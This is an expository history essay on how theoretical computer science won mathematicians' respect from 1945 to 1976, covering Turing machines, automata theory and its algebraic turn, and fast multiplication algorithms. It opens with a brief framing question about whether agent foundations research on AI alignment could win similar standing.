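# How theoretical computer science won mathematicians' respect, and whether agent foundations can do the same for AI alignment

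## What computing lacked in mathematicians' eyes, 1945 to 1966

Theoretical computer scientists define abstract machines and procedures exactly, then prove what these can and cannot do and what resources they need. The subject did not yet have a name in the early 1950s. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven unsolved problems. One of them, P versus NP, came from computing. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Another was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859.

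AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on the nature of ideal reasoning, decision-making and goal-directedness, done in the hope of aligning advanced AI. Theorems about idealized agents might win alignment mathematicians' respect, as theorems about idealized computers did for computing.

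Mathematical standing means acceptance by mathematicians. Opinions leave few direct records, so the evidence has to be what mathematicians did. Six kinds of action count as signs of acceptance. Mathematicians appoint people in the subject to posts, publish its papers in their journals, invite its researchers to speak at their congresses (above all the International Congress of Mathematicians, normally held every four years), include its questions in their lists of important problems, award it prizes, and use its results in their own work. The last sign is probably the strongest. A university may hire in a subject because students want it, but a mathematician who uses a theorem about computation to prove one about groups has little reason to do so except that the theorem helps.

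### Turing's machine

The oldest part of the theory predates the electronic computer. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure exact enough to follow without judgement, like the school method for long division. Mathematicians had used algorithms for millennia without defining the term. They came to need a definition because David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of his day, asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. Someone who found such a procedure could present it without a general definition, but proving that none exists requires first stating what counts as a procedure.

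Alan Turing, a young mathematician at Cambridge, offered a definition in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, which it scans one at a time. A fixed table lists, for each state and scanned symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing modelled the machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and his own machines printed the digits of a number without end. Daylight, in *Turing's Influence on Programming*, gives the example of one third, which is 0.010101... in binary. Two states are enough to print the digits after the point. In state A the machine writes 0, moves one square to the right and enters state B. In state B it writes 1, moves one square to the right and returns to state A. Turing also described a universal machine, which can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine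 whose description is written on its tape.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. A program could, for instance, run through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle since 1742, is false. A general test for halting would therefore settle the conjecture, along with a great many other questions. Turing's own machines never stopped. Logicians, among them Stephen Kleene and Martin Davis, later recast them as machines that take an input and halt with an answer, and Davis gave the halting problem its name.

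No such test exists, and the proof is short. If one existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and applies the test to P running on its own text. D would then run forever if the result was that P stops, and stop if the result was that P runs forever. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of the test's result, so the test is wrong in that case.

This was a fine theorem of logic, but it did little for the reputation of computing because few people connected the two. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whom Daylight cites, thought that Turing's paper had not attracted much attention among mathematicians at large until at least 1950. The entry for "Türing Machine" in a 1953 book on computing machines attributes the stray umlaut to an impression that "anything so incomprehensible must be Teutonic". Davis, who had taught logic and then programmed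 one of the early computers, published a textbook in 1958 that presented Turing machines as a model of real ones. An anonymous reviewer derided the connection. Davis later guessed that the reviewer was J. Barkley Rosser, a prominent logician who understood the mathematics well.

### Von Neumann's diagnosis

John von Neumann was the person best placed to make mathematicians take the computer seriously in the 1940s. He was one of the original six professors of mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton*, and in late 1945 he set out to build a computer there. According to the Institute's *Electronic Computer Project*, some of the faculty objected, while others, including the mathematician Oswald Veblen, supported the project, which was first housed in a basement. The objections are weak evidence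 of what mathematicians thought of computing, because the Institute had no laboratories and a professor could dislike having an engineering shop in the building without having any view on the theory of computation.

In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann called for a theory of automata, covering both digital computers and nervous systems, which he thought did not yet exist. The nearest thing available was formal logic, which he called "one of the technically most refractory parts of mathematics" (quoted in Mahoney, *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature*). Logic deals in rigid, all-or-none concepts and has little contact with the real and complex numbers. It is therefore cut off from analysis, the mathematics of continuous quantities, which he considered the most successful part of mathematics. Logicians have to work instead in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements,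 which he thought was the hardest area of all. Because a theory of digital automata would be part of logic, it seemed that it would have to be combinatorial too.

Von Neumann went on to say in the lecture that he expected the theory to draw on analysis rather than combinatorial mathematics. Mahoney ends the quotation before this and credits him with having suspected that the theory would come from combinatorial mathematics. Von Neumann had two reasons. The first was that a machine has to finish in a useful time, so the number of steps matters, whereas logicians ask only whether that number is finite. The second was that parts fail. He supposed that a typical problem might take as many as 10<sup>12</sup> operations, and an excellent relay of the time failed about once in 10<sup>9</sup>, which gives roughly a thousand errors per problem. A logic of automata would therefore need to handle small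 probabilities of error, and von Neumann thought this would bring it closer to thermodynamics and so to analysis.

He was wrong about the tools, at least for the next two decades, when the theory grew mostly out of logic, combinatorics and abstract algebra. He was much closer to right about the subject matter, since complexity theory later dealt mainly with counting steps. His diagnosis also suggests, though he did not draw this conclusion himself, that computing started at a disadvantage because computers were discrete and mathematicians' most powerful methods were for continuous objects.

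Ten years later the subject was still vague. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Claude Shannon (1958), the founder of information theory, described it as recent and "by no means sharply defined", bordering on logic, the engineering of large computers and neurophysiology. Its problems ranged from questions like Turing's to machines that repair or reproduce themselves. The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published the article, a survey of von Neumann's work, soon after his death. His fame probably did more than the subject to get it into print there, so its publication is weak evidence that mathematicians respected the subject.

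### A subject without an agenda

Computing lacked what Mahoney calls an agenda. An agenda is a shared sense of which questions need answers, which matter most, how hard they are and where the answers would lead, and Mahoney argues that every discipline is built around one. Newcomers learn a discipline by learning its agenda, and they gain standing by solving problems their colleagues already consider important. The best solutions add new problems to the agenda. A new discipline can form where several agendas meet. For example, engineers who designed switching circuits and logicians who studied idealized nerve nets turned out to be working on the same object, the finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on.

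By Mahoney's account, only two mathematical fields dealt with the computer when von Neumann gave his lecture. Mathematical logic treated computation at its most abstract and culminated in results about what no machine could compute. Boolean algebra, a calculus of true and false, described the circuits at the lowest level of the hardware. Nearly everything people did with computers fell between these two levels and had no theory.

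At the start of the 1960s, John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language LISP, tried to set an agenda for a mathematical science of computation. He wanted to be able to prove that two programs are equivalent, or that a program meets its specification, much as one deduces the planetary orbits from Newton's laws. He told a congress in 1962 that most current work on automata was irrelevant. Mahoney finds that McCarthy's programme won little support in the United States, though it did better in Europe, and that McCarthy did not yet have the mathematics it required. Because an agenda in Mahoney's sense has to be shared, McCarthy's own list of aims did not count as one.

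Mahoney is writing about standing within a discipline, which is easier to get than standing among mathematicians. People in computing could agree among themselves on what was important and still not impress a number theorist. To impress mathematicians, they needed either to solve a problem that mathematicians already had or to pose one that mathematicians would come to want solved. Turing had solved an existing problem in 1936, but he did it as a logician, before there was a computing profession to share the credit.

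The lack of a theory was also a practical problem for people who wanted careers in computing. In *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, the historian of computing Haigh (2014) notes that in the early 1950s there were no computer science departments, journals or textbooks. People who worked on computers held posts in mathematics, physics or electrical engineering, and had to defend the study of computing "as a means, not as an end in itself". Haigh thinks the new field needed its own body of rigorous theory to win respect in elite universities. Hardware already belonged to the engineers, and numerical analysis, the mathematics of approximate calculation, was too closely tied to the computer centres, where it served physicists and engineers.

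### The adoption of Turing

Some of that theory came from Turing's paper through a small group in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for people in computing. John W. Carr III, Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis worked on what they called automatic programming, using programs to translate something like ordinary mathematical notation into computer instructions. Gorn had trained in mathematics and describes himself in *Adapting to Computer Science* (Gorn, 1990) as a mathematician who adapted to the new subject.

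At a conference in Washington in 1954, most speakers presented translators for one particular machine. Gorn, and Carr with a co-author, wanted a notation that would work for any machine and looked to mathematical logic for help. By 1957 Gorn had made the idea precise. In the version Daylight quotes, a program is a set of specifications for a special-purpose machine, and the general-purpose computer imitates that machine when it runs the program. The computer therefore acts as Turing's universal machine, and hardware and software are interchangeable in principle, because a program can make one machine behave like another. In 1959 Andrew Booth told a conference in Brighton that all automatic programming rested on Turing's theorem. He said this was recognized late because the people who built the first computers were nearly the only ones who used them, and they knew their machines too well to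 need translators.

*Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?* (Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol, 2015) uses the minutes of the ACM's council to trace how the ACM came to honour Turing. In August 1965 the programme committee proposed an annual lecture in his name. A year later the chairman of the awards committee argued that an award would improve the ACM's image as a professional society, and suggested calling it "The Von Neuman Award" or "The Turing Award". (Haigh dates the naming of the award to 1965, which is hard to reconcile with the 1966 minutes.) The first Turing Award went to Perlis in 1966. Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol suggest, explicitly as speculation, that von Neumann's name lost because people associated him with hardware and with conservative Cold War politics.

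A prize is one of the six signs, but this one does not count because a computing society gave it to its own former president. It is better evidence that some computing people wanted to trace their field back to a theorist.

The ancestry was also partly a later construction. Turing edited no journal in the field, founded no degree programme and took no part in the ACM. Haigh compares the discipline to a house whose foundations go in last, because others took the 1936 paper from mathematical logic and made it the foundation of a discipline that was already being built. Daylight's *Towards a Historical Notion of ‘Turing—the Father of Computer Science’* (2015) calls the popular belief in his early influence on computer builders "deeply misleading", and lists Howard Aiken and Konrad Zuse among the pioneers who worked without his universal machine. Davis and the philosopher Jack Copeland, by contrast,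 both give Turing's idea a central part in the invention of the modern computer, and scholars still dispute whether it influenced von Neumann's design of 1945. The dispute matters less for programming, because citations from the 1950s show programmers finding in Turing's theorem an explanation of what they were already doing.

### Whose subject was it?

In 1967 people still disagreed about whether computer science was mathematics. That August, George Forsythe, of Stanford's young computer science department, discussed the question before a panel of the Mathematical Association of America in Toronto (*What to Do Till the Computer Scientist Comes*, Forsythe 1967). He had heard that most administrators in Washington considered computer science part of applied mathematics, but he believed that most computer scientists in universities would disagree. He said he would have to ask the mathematicians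 for their own opinion. A National Academy of Sciences committee had partly agreed with the administrators by calling computer science a mathematical science. Forsythe thought the question was intellectually sterile but very important institutionally, because universities and granting agencies organize themselves by such labels.

The United States and Canada already had about 30 computer science departments. Forsythe approved, because he doubted that mathematicians or engineers would study computers well if they were in charge. Not every university had created such a department. According to Harvard Magazine's *A Science Is Born* (2020), students in Harvard's computation laboratory between 1966 and 1975 mostly took their degrees in applied mathematics, mathematics or physics. Quanta Magazine's *Does Computer Science Need Computers?* describes a letter to the journal *Science* that Perlis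 signed with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon a year after he received the first Turing Award. The letter defined computer science as simply "the study of computers", a definition that did not mention mathematics.

Forsythe acknowledged that a mathematician would find computer science "poor in theorems and general theories", with most of its knowledge consisting of design techniques. Only about a tenth of Stanford's graduate students in the subject worked on numerical mathematics, compared with half on programming languages and systems and two fifths on artificial intelligence. He asked his audience not to judge the computer scientist as a mathematician, "for he isn't one and isn't supposed to be one". He expected the shortage of theory to pass, and compared it to the state of analysis in the time after Newton.

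He also told the mathematicians where they might find problems worth their time. Turing and others had shown that some problems have no algorithm. Forsythe said that even when an algorithm exists, people still needed to know how much storage it would take and how long it would run. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and a few others had some results on the complexity of computable functions, but nearly everything else remained to be done.

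## Automata theory becomes a branch of algebra, 1956 to 1976

When Forsythe spoke in 1967, mathematicians' journals had already begun to publish papers on finite automata, the simplest machines in theoretical computer science. These papers increasingly used methods from abstract algebra.

A finite automaton has a finite set of states. One is the starting state, and some are accepting states. A table gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. The machine reads a string of symbols once, from left to right, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1 and the states are Even and Odd. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. If Even is both the starting state and the only accepting state, the machine accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s.

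Computer scientists call any set of strings a language. A language is regular if one can build it from finite sets of strings with three operations: merging two languages, joining the strings of one language to the strings of another, and repetition, written with a star, which joins any number of strings from the same language. For example, the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s form a regular language, because one can build each of them by joining pieces that are either a single 0 or a pair of 1s with only 0s between them.

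While studying idealized nerve nets, Kleene proved that finite automata accept exactly the regular languages, although the two definitions have nothing obvious in common. Lipton (2023), in *Rabin-Scott Time*, dates the theorem to 1951, but the final version appeared only in 1956, in a volume of Princeton's *Annals of Mathematics Studies*.

Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, students of the Princeton logician Alonzo Church, took up finite automata at IBM in the summer of 1957. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), they objected that the Turing machine was too general to model a real computer, because nobody can say in advance how much tape it will need. A finite automaton can do much less, but algorithms can answer some questions about it that are undecidable for Turing machines, such as whether it accepts any string at all. If the automaton has r states, it is enough to try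 the strings of fewer than r symbols. Any longer string takes the machine through some state twice, and cutting out the symbols between the two visits leaves a shorter string with the same outcome. Rabin and Scott gave a similar test for whether two automata accept the same language.

Having only finitely many states also limits what the machines can do. No finite automaton accepts exactly the strings that consist of some 0s, a single 1 and then the same number of 0s again. Its state would have to record how many 0s it had read, but with finitely many states, two different numbers of 0s, say five and eight, must leave it in the same state. If it accepts eight 0s, a 1 and eight 0s, it therefore also wrongly accepts five 0s, a 1 and eight 0s.

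### Machines with a choice of moves

Rabin and Scott also let the table list several possible next states, or none, which makes the machine nondeterministic. It accepts a string if at least one sequence of permitted moves ends in an accepting state, and probability plays no part. Rabin told Shasha in *An Interview with Michael Rabin* that they had no deep philosophical reason for the idea, which was "just one of the variants" they tried. Theorists later used nondeterminism to define NP.

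Rabin and Scott proved that the extra freedom does not make the machine more powerful. Their subset construction turns any nondeterministic automaton into an ordinary one that accepts the same language. The new machine keeps track of every state the old one could be in, using each set of old states as a single state of its own. It begins with the set of the old machine's starting states. At each symbol, it moves to the set of all states the old machine could reach from any state in the current set by reading that symbol. It accepts the string if the final set includes an accepting state. A machine with n states has only 2<sup>n</sup> sets of states, so the new machine is finite. It never has a choice, because each set and symbol lead to just one next set.

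Consider the strings of 0s and 1s in which the second symbol from the end is 1. A nondeterministic machine needs three states. It stays in Wait for as long as it likes. When it reads a 1, it may guess that this is the second symbol from the end and move to Next. Any further symbol takes it from Next to Done, which is the accepting state and has no moves out of it. A wrong guess does no harm, because the machine accepts if any sequence of guesses works. The subset construction gives this ordinary machine:

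| Current set | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {Wait} | {Wait} | {Wait, Next} | no |
| {Wait, Next} | {Wait, Done} | {Wait, Next, Done} | no |
| {Wait, Done} | {Wait} | {Wait, Next} | yes |
| {Wait, Next, Done} | {Wait, Done} | {Wait, Next, Done} | yes |

The three states have eight subsets, but the machine can reach only these four. Each one records the last two symbols.

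If the condition is that the k-th symbol from the end is 1, a nondeterministic machine needs k + 1 states, made up of the state Wait and a chain of k states after it. An ordinary machine needs 2<sup>k</sup>. Any two different strings of length k differ at some position, say the i-th. Adding the same i − 1 symbols to the end of both makes that position the k-th from the end, so the machine must accept one string and reject the other. It can do this only if the two original strings left it in different states. There are 2<sup>k</sup> strings of length k, so the machine needs at least 2<sup>k</sup> states. For k = 30, the nondeterministic machine needs 31 states and the ordinary machine needs more than a billion.

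The difference matters to anyone who searches a text for a pattern. Lipton explains that a program can avoid building the huge machine by updating the current set of states as it reads. Ken Thompson and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories used essentially this method.

### From machines to monoids

Rabin and Scott noticed that strings form an algebra in which joining them is the multiplication, but they did little with it. Mahoney credits the French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger with making algebra the basis of automata theory, in a series of papers from 1958 to 1962. Schützenberger used the monoid, a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. A group is a monoid in which every element also has an inverse.

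Every language has a syntactic monoid, whose elements are classes of equivalent strings. Two strings x and y are equivalent if, for all strings z and w, the string zxw is in the language exactly when zyw is. To multiply two classes, one takes a string from each, joins them and finds the class of the result, which is the same whichever strings one picks. John Myhill had proved that some finite automaton accepts a language exactly when the number of classes is finite, and Rabin and Scott published his theorem with his permission.

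The language of strings that end in 1 is a small example with three classes: E, which holds only the empty string, A, the strings that end in 0, and B, the strings that end in 1. The empty string is not in A because putting 1 in front of it gives 1, which is in the language, while putting 1 in front of 0 gives 10, which is not. E is the identity. In the other products, the right-hand part determines the last symbol, so AA = BA = A and AB = BB = B.

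The language of strings with an even number of 1s has two classes, even and odd. Concatenating two odd strings gives an even one, and the even class is the identity, so the odd class is its own inverse and the monoid is a group with two elements.

Schützenberger proved in 1965 that a regular language is star-free if and only if its syntactic monoid contains only trivial groups, meaning groups with one element. A language is star-free if one can build it from finite sets of strings by merging, joining and taking complements (all the strings that are not in a given language), without using the star for repetition. For example, the complement of the empty language is the set of all strings, and joining a 1 to the end of each gives the strings that end in 1, so that language is star-free. In the monoid of E, A and B, no two elements form a group. The monoid for an even number of 1s is a group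 of two elements, so that language has no star-free description.

A search could never have established this, because there are infinitely many descriptions to try. The monoid is finite, so one can compute and inspect it. In terms of the machine, a group inside the monoid means that the machine can count in cycles, as the even-odd machine does when it reads a run of 1s. Without such a group, repeating the same string eventually stops having any effect.

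Schützenberger himself brought the subject to algebraists. He published *Sur les monoïdes finis n'ayant que des sous-groupes triviaux* (1964) in the proceedings of the Séminaire Dubreil, a Paris seminar on algebra and number theory, and *Sur certains sous-monoïdes libres* (1965) in the *Bulletin de la Société Mathématique de France*.

### Two theorems in the *Transactions*

Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes showed how to decompose finite automata. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (Zimmermann, 2020) gives a plain version of their result, in which any finite automaton can be decomposed into permutation automata and reset automata connected in a cascade. In a permutation automaton, each symbol only shuffles the states, so no information is lost. In a reset automaton, each symbol either leaves the state alone or sends the machine to one particular state, whatever state it was in. In a cascade,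 each machine receives the input and the states of the machines ahead of it, but nothing feeds back. For example, a counter that cycles through four states is a cascade of two machines that each cycle through two. The first switches at every step, and the second switches only when the first returns to zero, like the wheels of an odometer.

*Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (Krohn and Rhodes, 1965) states the result for finite semigroups, which are like monoids but need not have an identity. The permutation parts come from simple groups, which do not break down into smaller groups. Krohn and Rhodes called these "primes" by analogy with the prime factors of a number. A decomposition needs only the simple groups that already occur within the machine's semigroup. The resets all come from the three-element monoid of E, A and B above, which works as a one-bit memory.

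Krohn and Rhodes then asked which machines one can build from counters, delays and these small memories. A machine that reads the same string repeatedly may go round a cycle of states whose length is a prime number. If every such prime is odd, one can build the machine from counters of those lengths, together with the delays and memories. The proof depends on Walter Feit and John Thompson's theorem about groups with an odd number of elements, which had filled 255 pages of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* in 1963. So a major new theorem of group theory had a consequence for the design of machines. Krohn and Rhodes also pointed out that they had used machines to prove facts about semigroups.

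The *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* published the paper. Three years later, *Decomposition theorems for finite sequential machines* (1968), published in the *Israel Journal of Mathematics*, gave a different proof and showed that a single basic function is enough if machines can be connected in more ways.

Automata also proved useful in logic. Turing had shown that no procedure decides every statement of formal logic, but logicians still wanted procedures for restricted parts of mathematics. Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot found that they could use automata to construct them. Elgot's *Decision problems of finite automata design and related arithmetics* (1961) appeared in the *Transactions* four years before Krohn and Rhodes's paper.

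The method is easiest to follow for statements about the whole numbers, the operation of adding one, and finite sets of numbers. A finite set can be written as a string with a 1 at the position of each member, and the statement can then be translated into an automaton piece by piece. "There is a set such that" becomes a nondeterministic machine that guesses the set. "Not" becomes a swap of accepting and non-accepting states. The swap works only for a deterministic machine, so the subset construction is first used to make the machine deterministic. The statement is true exactly when the final automaton accepts some string, and Rabin and Scott had a test for that.

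Büchi used automata that read infinite strings to extend the method to infinite sets. He then asked whether it would still work with two successor operations instead of one. With two, the numbers form an infinite tree instead of a line, where every node has a left child and a right child.

In *Decidability of Second-Order Theories and Automata on Infinite Trees*, Rabin (1968) announced in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* that the answer was yes. A procedure can decide the truth of every statement about the infinite tree, including statements about arbitrary sets of nodes. Rabin (1969), a 35-page paper with the same title, gave the proof in the *Transactions*. Handling "not" is much harder on trees, because the subset construction has no general counterpart. Rabin told Shasha that this was the most difficult research he had ever done, and that the proof uses induction up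 to the first uncountable ordinal, even though the machines are finite and the tree is countable.

Many other decision problems turned out to be translations of this one. Andrzej Grzegorczyk had asked about the closed subsets of the real line and how they contain one another. Rabin's theorem gives a procedure that decides every elementary statement about that structure. This seems better evidence of automata theory's standing among mathematicians than any number of theorems about machines alone, because Grzegorczyk's question had nothing to do with computing. Rabin described his theory of tree automata as "a chapter in combinatorial mathematics which may be of independent interest".

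### Grammars, compilers and McCarthy's objection

McCarthy dismissed most automata theory in 1962 because, as Mahoney quotes him, computer science should study how programs represent procedures and how a computer's memory represents data. His objection had some merit. Rabin and Scott had granted that a real machine may have billions of states, but replied that only the finiteness of the number mattered for the theory. Knowing that the number was finite would have been little help to a programmer who wanted to know whether a program was correct.

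The best answer to McCarthy came from extending automata theory to grammars. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky began to study grammars as mathematical objects, and he later sorted them into four classes, each corresponding to a class of machines. The most useful class for computing was the context-free grammars, which are lists of rules for replacing a symbol with a string regardless of what surrounds the symbol. For example, starting from S, the rules "replace S with 0S0" and "replace S with 1" produce exactly the strings with equal numbers of 0s on either side of a single 1. No finite automaton can recognize this set of strings. Nested brackets in a formula have the same pattern. The corresponding machine, the pushdown automaton, is a finite automaton with a stack, a memory from which it can take only the item it stored last. Chomsky proved in 1962 that nondeterministic pushdown automata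 recognize exactly the context-free languages.

The report that defined the programming language Algol 60 set out its syntax in a notation now called Backus-Naur form, and Seymour Ginsburg and Gordon Rice showed that portions of Algol written this way were context-free. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the crispness of the notation inspired Edward Irons, a graduate student at Yale, to try to build compilers directly from it. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and its first job is to work out the program's grammatical structure. Others later automated the building of this part of the compiler. Work that had once taken a large team became a homework assignment, and the resulting compilers had fewer errors.

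McCarthy was therefore wrong that the theory missed what computing needed, at least for grammar, but he was right that it left out meaning. A grammar determines whether a program is well formed, but it cannot show that the program does what its author intended. The mathematics for that came later and from elsewhere. A stored program can operate on other programs, including itself, but ordinary set theory has no convenient way to represent a function that takes itself as an argument. At the end of the 1960s, Scott found a consistent model for such functions in continuous lattices. A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Lattices were the speciality of the Harvard algebraist Garrett Birkhoff.

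### Which mathematicians were persuaded

Rabin remembered little respect for computing at first. He became a full professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem by the age of 33, but he told Shasha that this was entirely on the merit of his work in logic and algebra. He said there was "absolutely no appreciation" of his work on computing, and that mathematicians "did not recognize the emerging new field". He was recalling a single university, decades later. Elgot's 1961 paper in the *Transactions* is slight evidence against his account, though editors can accept a good paper in logic without forming any opinion of computing.

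By about 1970, *Mathematical Reviews*, which summarizes and classifies new mathematical papers, had given theoretical computer science its own heading. Birkhoff wrote an article on algebra and computing around the same time, and Mahoney quotes his admission in it that he had regarded finite Boolean algebras as trivial for thirty years. Each is essentially the collection of all subsets of some finite set, so there is only one of each possible size, which left algebraists nothing to classify.

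Engineers had asked Birkhoff different questions. One was how to find the shortest formula for a given true-or-false function, which matters for building circuits. There are more than four billion such functions with only five inputs. Another was how many binary strings of a given length one can choose so that any two differ in at least a certain number of places, which matters for error-correcting codes. Birkhoff concluded that practical work can turn up natural questions that pure theorists miss, and that are easy to state but very hard to answer. His examples came from circuits and codes, so they are better evidence that computing is mathematically interesting than that automata theory is.

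Paul Cohn lectured on algebra and language theory in 1973, when computer scientists were already using his textbook *Universal Algebra*. He said that mathematical models of languages were interacting vigorously with noncommutative algebra and that both fields were benefiting. The *Bulletin of the London Mathematical Society* published the lecture, and Cohn included it as a chapter in the second edition of his book.

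The most eminent convert was Samuel Eilenberg, a founder of category theory and a member of Bourbaki, the French group famous for its devotion to pure mathematics. He planned four volumes under the title *Automata, Languages, and Machines*, and two came out, in 1974 and 1976 (Straubing, 1980, *On finite ℐ-trivial monoids*). In the preface, which Mahoney quotes, Eilenberg wrote of "deep results which merit becoming part of mathematics, regardless of any external motivation". He predicted that algebraists would eventually treat some of them as standard. He still kept a connection to computing, holding that a proof that something exists is of no interest without an algorithm that produces it.

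His prediction came true within one branch of algebra. Schützenberger posed a question about classes of finite semigroups at a symposium in St Andrews in 1976, and the *Proceedings of the Edinburgh Mathematical Society* published a paper on it, *On a problem of M. P. Schützenberger*, in 1980. Cain (2023), a text on semigroups, covers the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, syntactic monoids and Schützenberger's theorem as ordinary parts of the subject.

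The mathematicians who were persuaded were mostly algebraists and logicians, who already had the concepts to follow the work. The algebraists also had a motive to welcome it. Birkhoff's father, also a mathematician, had once asked him what possible use his lattices might have, and Birkhoff could now point to computing. There is little sign that automata theory changed the minds of analysts, geometers or number theorists in these years.

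Even the mathematicians won over to automata theory admired the algebra more than the machines, and the subject soon split into an algebraic side and a computing side. Schützenberger's student Dominique Perrin, whom Mahoney cites, distinguishes Eilenberg's highly mathematical version from the textbooks of Alfred Aho, John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman, who adapted the theory for people who worked with computers. Rabin had said in 1964 that any generalization of the finite automaton should start from an intuitive notion of a machine, and the textbook writers kept to that. The algebraic work moved further from computing. Zimmermann wrote his 2020 introduction because he thought the Krohn-Rhodes theorem was still inaccessible to most working computer scientists.

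## The analysis of algorithms, 1960 to 1976

The algebra of automata was little help in working out how long an algorithm would run, the practical question that Forsythe put to mathematicians in 1967. A few people had already begun to work on that question, and the subject started with a result about ordinary multiplication.

A running time in seconds depends on the machine, so theorists count elementary steps, such as operations on single digits, and ask how the count grows with the size n of the input. They describe the growth in a notation number theorists have used since the 1890s. A quantity f(n) is O(g(n)) if there is a constant c such that f(n) is at most c × g(n) for every large enough n. For example, 3n² + 10n + 5 is O(n²), because it is less than 4n² once n reaches 11. The notation ignores constant factors, which a faster machine would change anyway. An algorithm that takes 100n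 steps is slower than one that takes n² steps when n is 50, but a thousand times faster when n is 100,000.

The symbol O sets only an upper limit on growth. In 1976 Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to establish the subject, proposed two more symbols that theorists still use. Ω(g(n)) means growth at least as fast as g(n), and Θ(g(n)) means growth at the same rate as g(n).

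The number of steps also depends on which input of size n the algorithm receives. Someone who looks for a name in an unsorted list of n names makes n comparisons in the worst case. The average is (n + 1)/2 if the name is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. A worst-case figure is an upper limit for every input, but an average is reliable only if the assumption about how often each input occurs is accurate.

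### Kolmogorov's conjecture

Adding two n-digit numbers takes O(n) steps, and no method can do much better, because any method must read every digit. The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes n² single-digit multiplications. Kolmogorov conjectured that every multiplication method needs on the order of n² steps. According to *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, a 2018 post on a University of Seville mathematics blog, he reasoned that the school method was thousands of years old and that someone would have found a better one by now.

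Kolmogorov stated the conjecture at a Moscow seminar in the autumn of 1960. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, set out to prove it but refuted it within a week. In *The complexity of computations*, a memoir quoted in the Seville post, Karatsuba (1995) recalls that the algorithm he had meant to use for a lower bound was in fact a faster way to multiply. Kolmogorov was "very agitated". He explained the method himself at the next meeting, which was the seminar's last.

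The trick works even on two-digit numbers. To multiply 74 by 26, the school method uses four products of single digits. The hundreds come from 7 × 2 = 14 and the units from 4 × 6 = 24. The tens come from 7 × 6 = 42 and 4 × 2 = 8, which add up to 50. The answer is 1400 + 500 + 24 = 1924. The products 42 and 8 are needed only for their sum, which can be found with one multiplication instead of two. The product of 7 − 4 and 6 − 2 is 12, and adding 14 and 24, which are needed anyway, gives 50. In general, if the two numbers have digits a, b and c, d, then ad + bc = (a − b)(d − c) + ac + bd.

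Using three multiplications instead of four doesn't save time on numbers this small, because the extra additions and subtractions take time too. The method saves time on long numbers, where it can be applied repeatedly. To multiply two 2n-digit numbers, we split each into halves and treat each half as a single digit. The same identity reduces the problem to three products of n-digit numbers, then to nine products of numbers half as long, and so on down to single digits. If n = 2<sup>k</sup>, multiplying two n-digit numbers takes k rounds of halving and ends in 3<sup>k</sup> single-digit multiplications, compared with 4<sup>k</sup> = n² for the school method. Since 3 = 2<sup>log₂ 3</sup>, 3<sup>k</sup> equals n<sup>log₂ 3</sup>, or about n<sup>1.585</sup>.

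The additions do not change this growth rate. If M(n) is the total number of steps for n digits, then M(2n) ≤ 3M(n) + an for some constant a. The number of steps spent on additions grows by a factor of 3/2 from each round to the next, so all the rounds together take at most a constant times as many as the last, and the total is still at most a constant times 3<sup>k</sup>. For numbers of 1,024 digits, the method needs 59,049 single-digit multiplications instead of 1,048,576.

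Kolmogorov presented the result to the Soviet Academy's *Doklady*, which published it in two pages as *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (Karatsuba and Ofman, 1962). In their survey *Multiplication*, Gashkov and Sergeev (2020) date the theory of fast computation from this paper. The result was a sensation because many people had believed that the school method was optimal. It also made other arithmetic operations faster, since they rely on multiplication, and the same technique of reducing a large problem to smaller copies of itself worked directly for many of them.

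Andrei Toom, another Moscow student, soon found a faster method by cutting the numbers into more than two pieces. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reached O(n log n log log n) with the discrete Fourier transform. Their method came closer to what von Neumann had hoped for in 1948, since Fourier's methods belong to analysis. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven removed the log log n factor in 2019, and the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the subject, published their proof. Nobody has proved that n log n is the best possible.

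Strassen had already found a similar saving for matrices, the square arrays of numbers used to solve systems of linear equations. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 he found a way to do it with seven. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the trick can be repeated, as Karatsuba's can. Repeating it multiplies n × n matrices in O(n<sup>2.81</sup>) steps instead of the usual n³, because log₂ 7 is about 2.807. Strassen called his paper *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal* because n linear equations in n unknowns can also be solved in O(n<sup>2.81</sup>) steps, while Gaussian elimination, the textbook method, takes on the order of n³.

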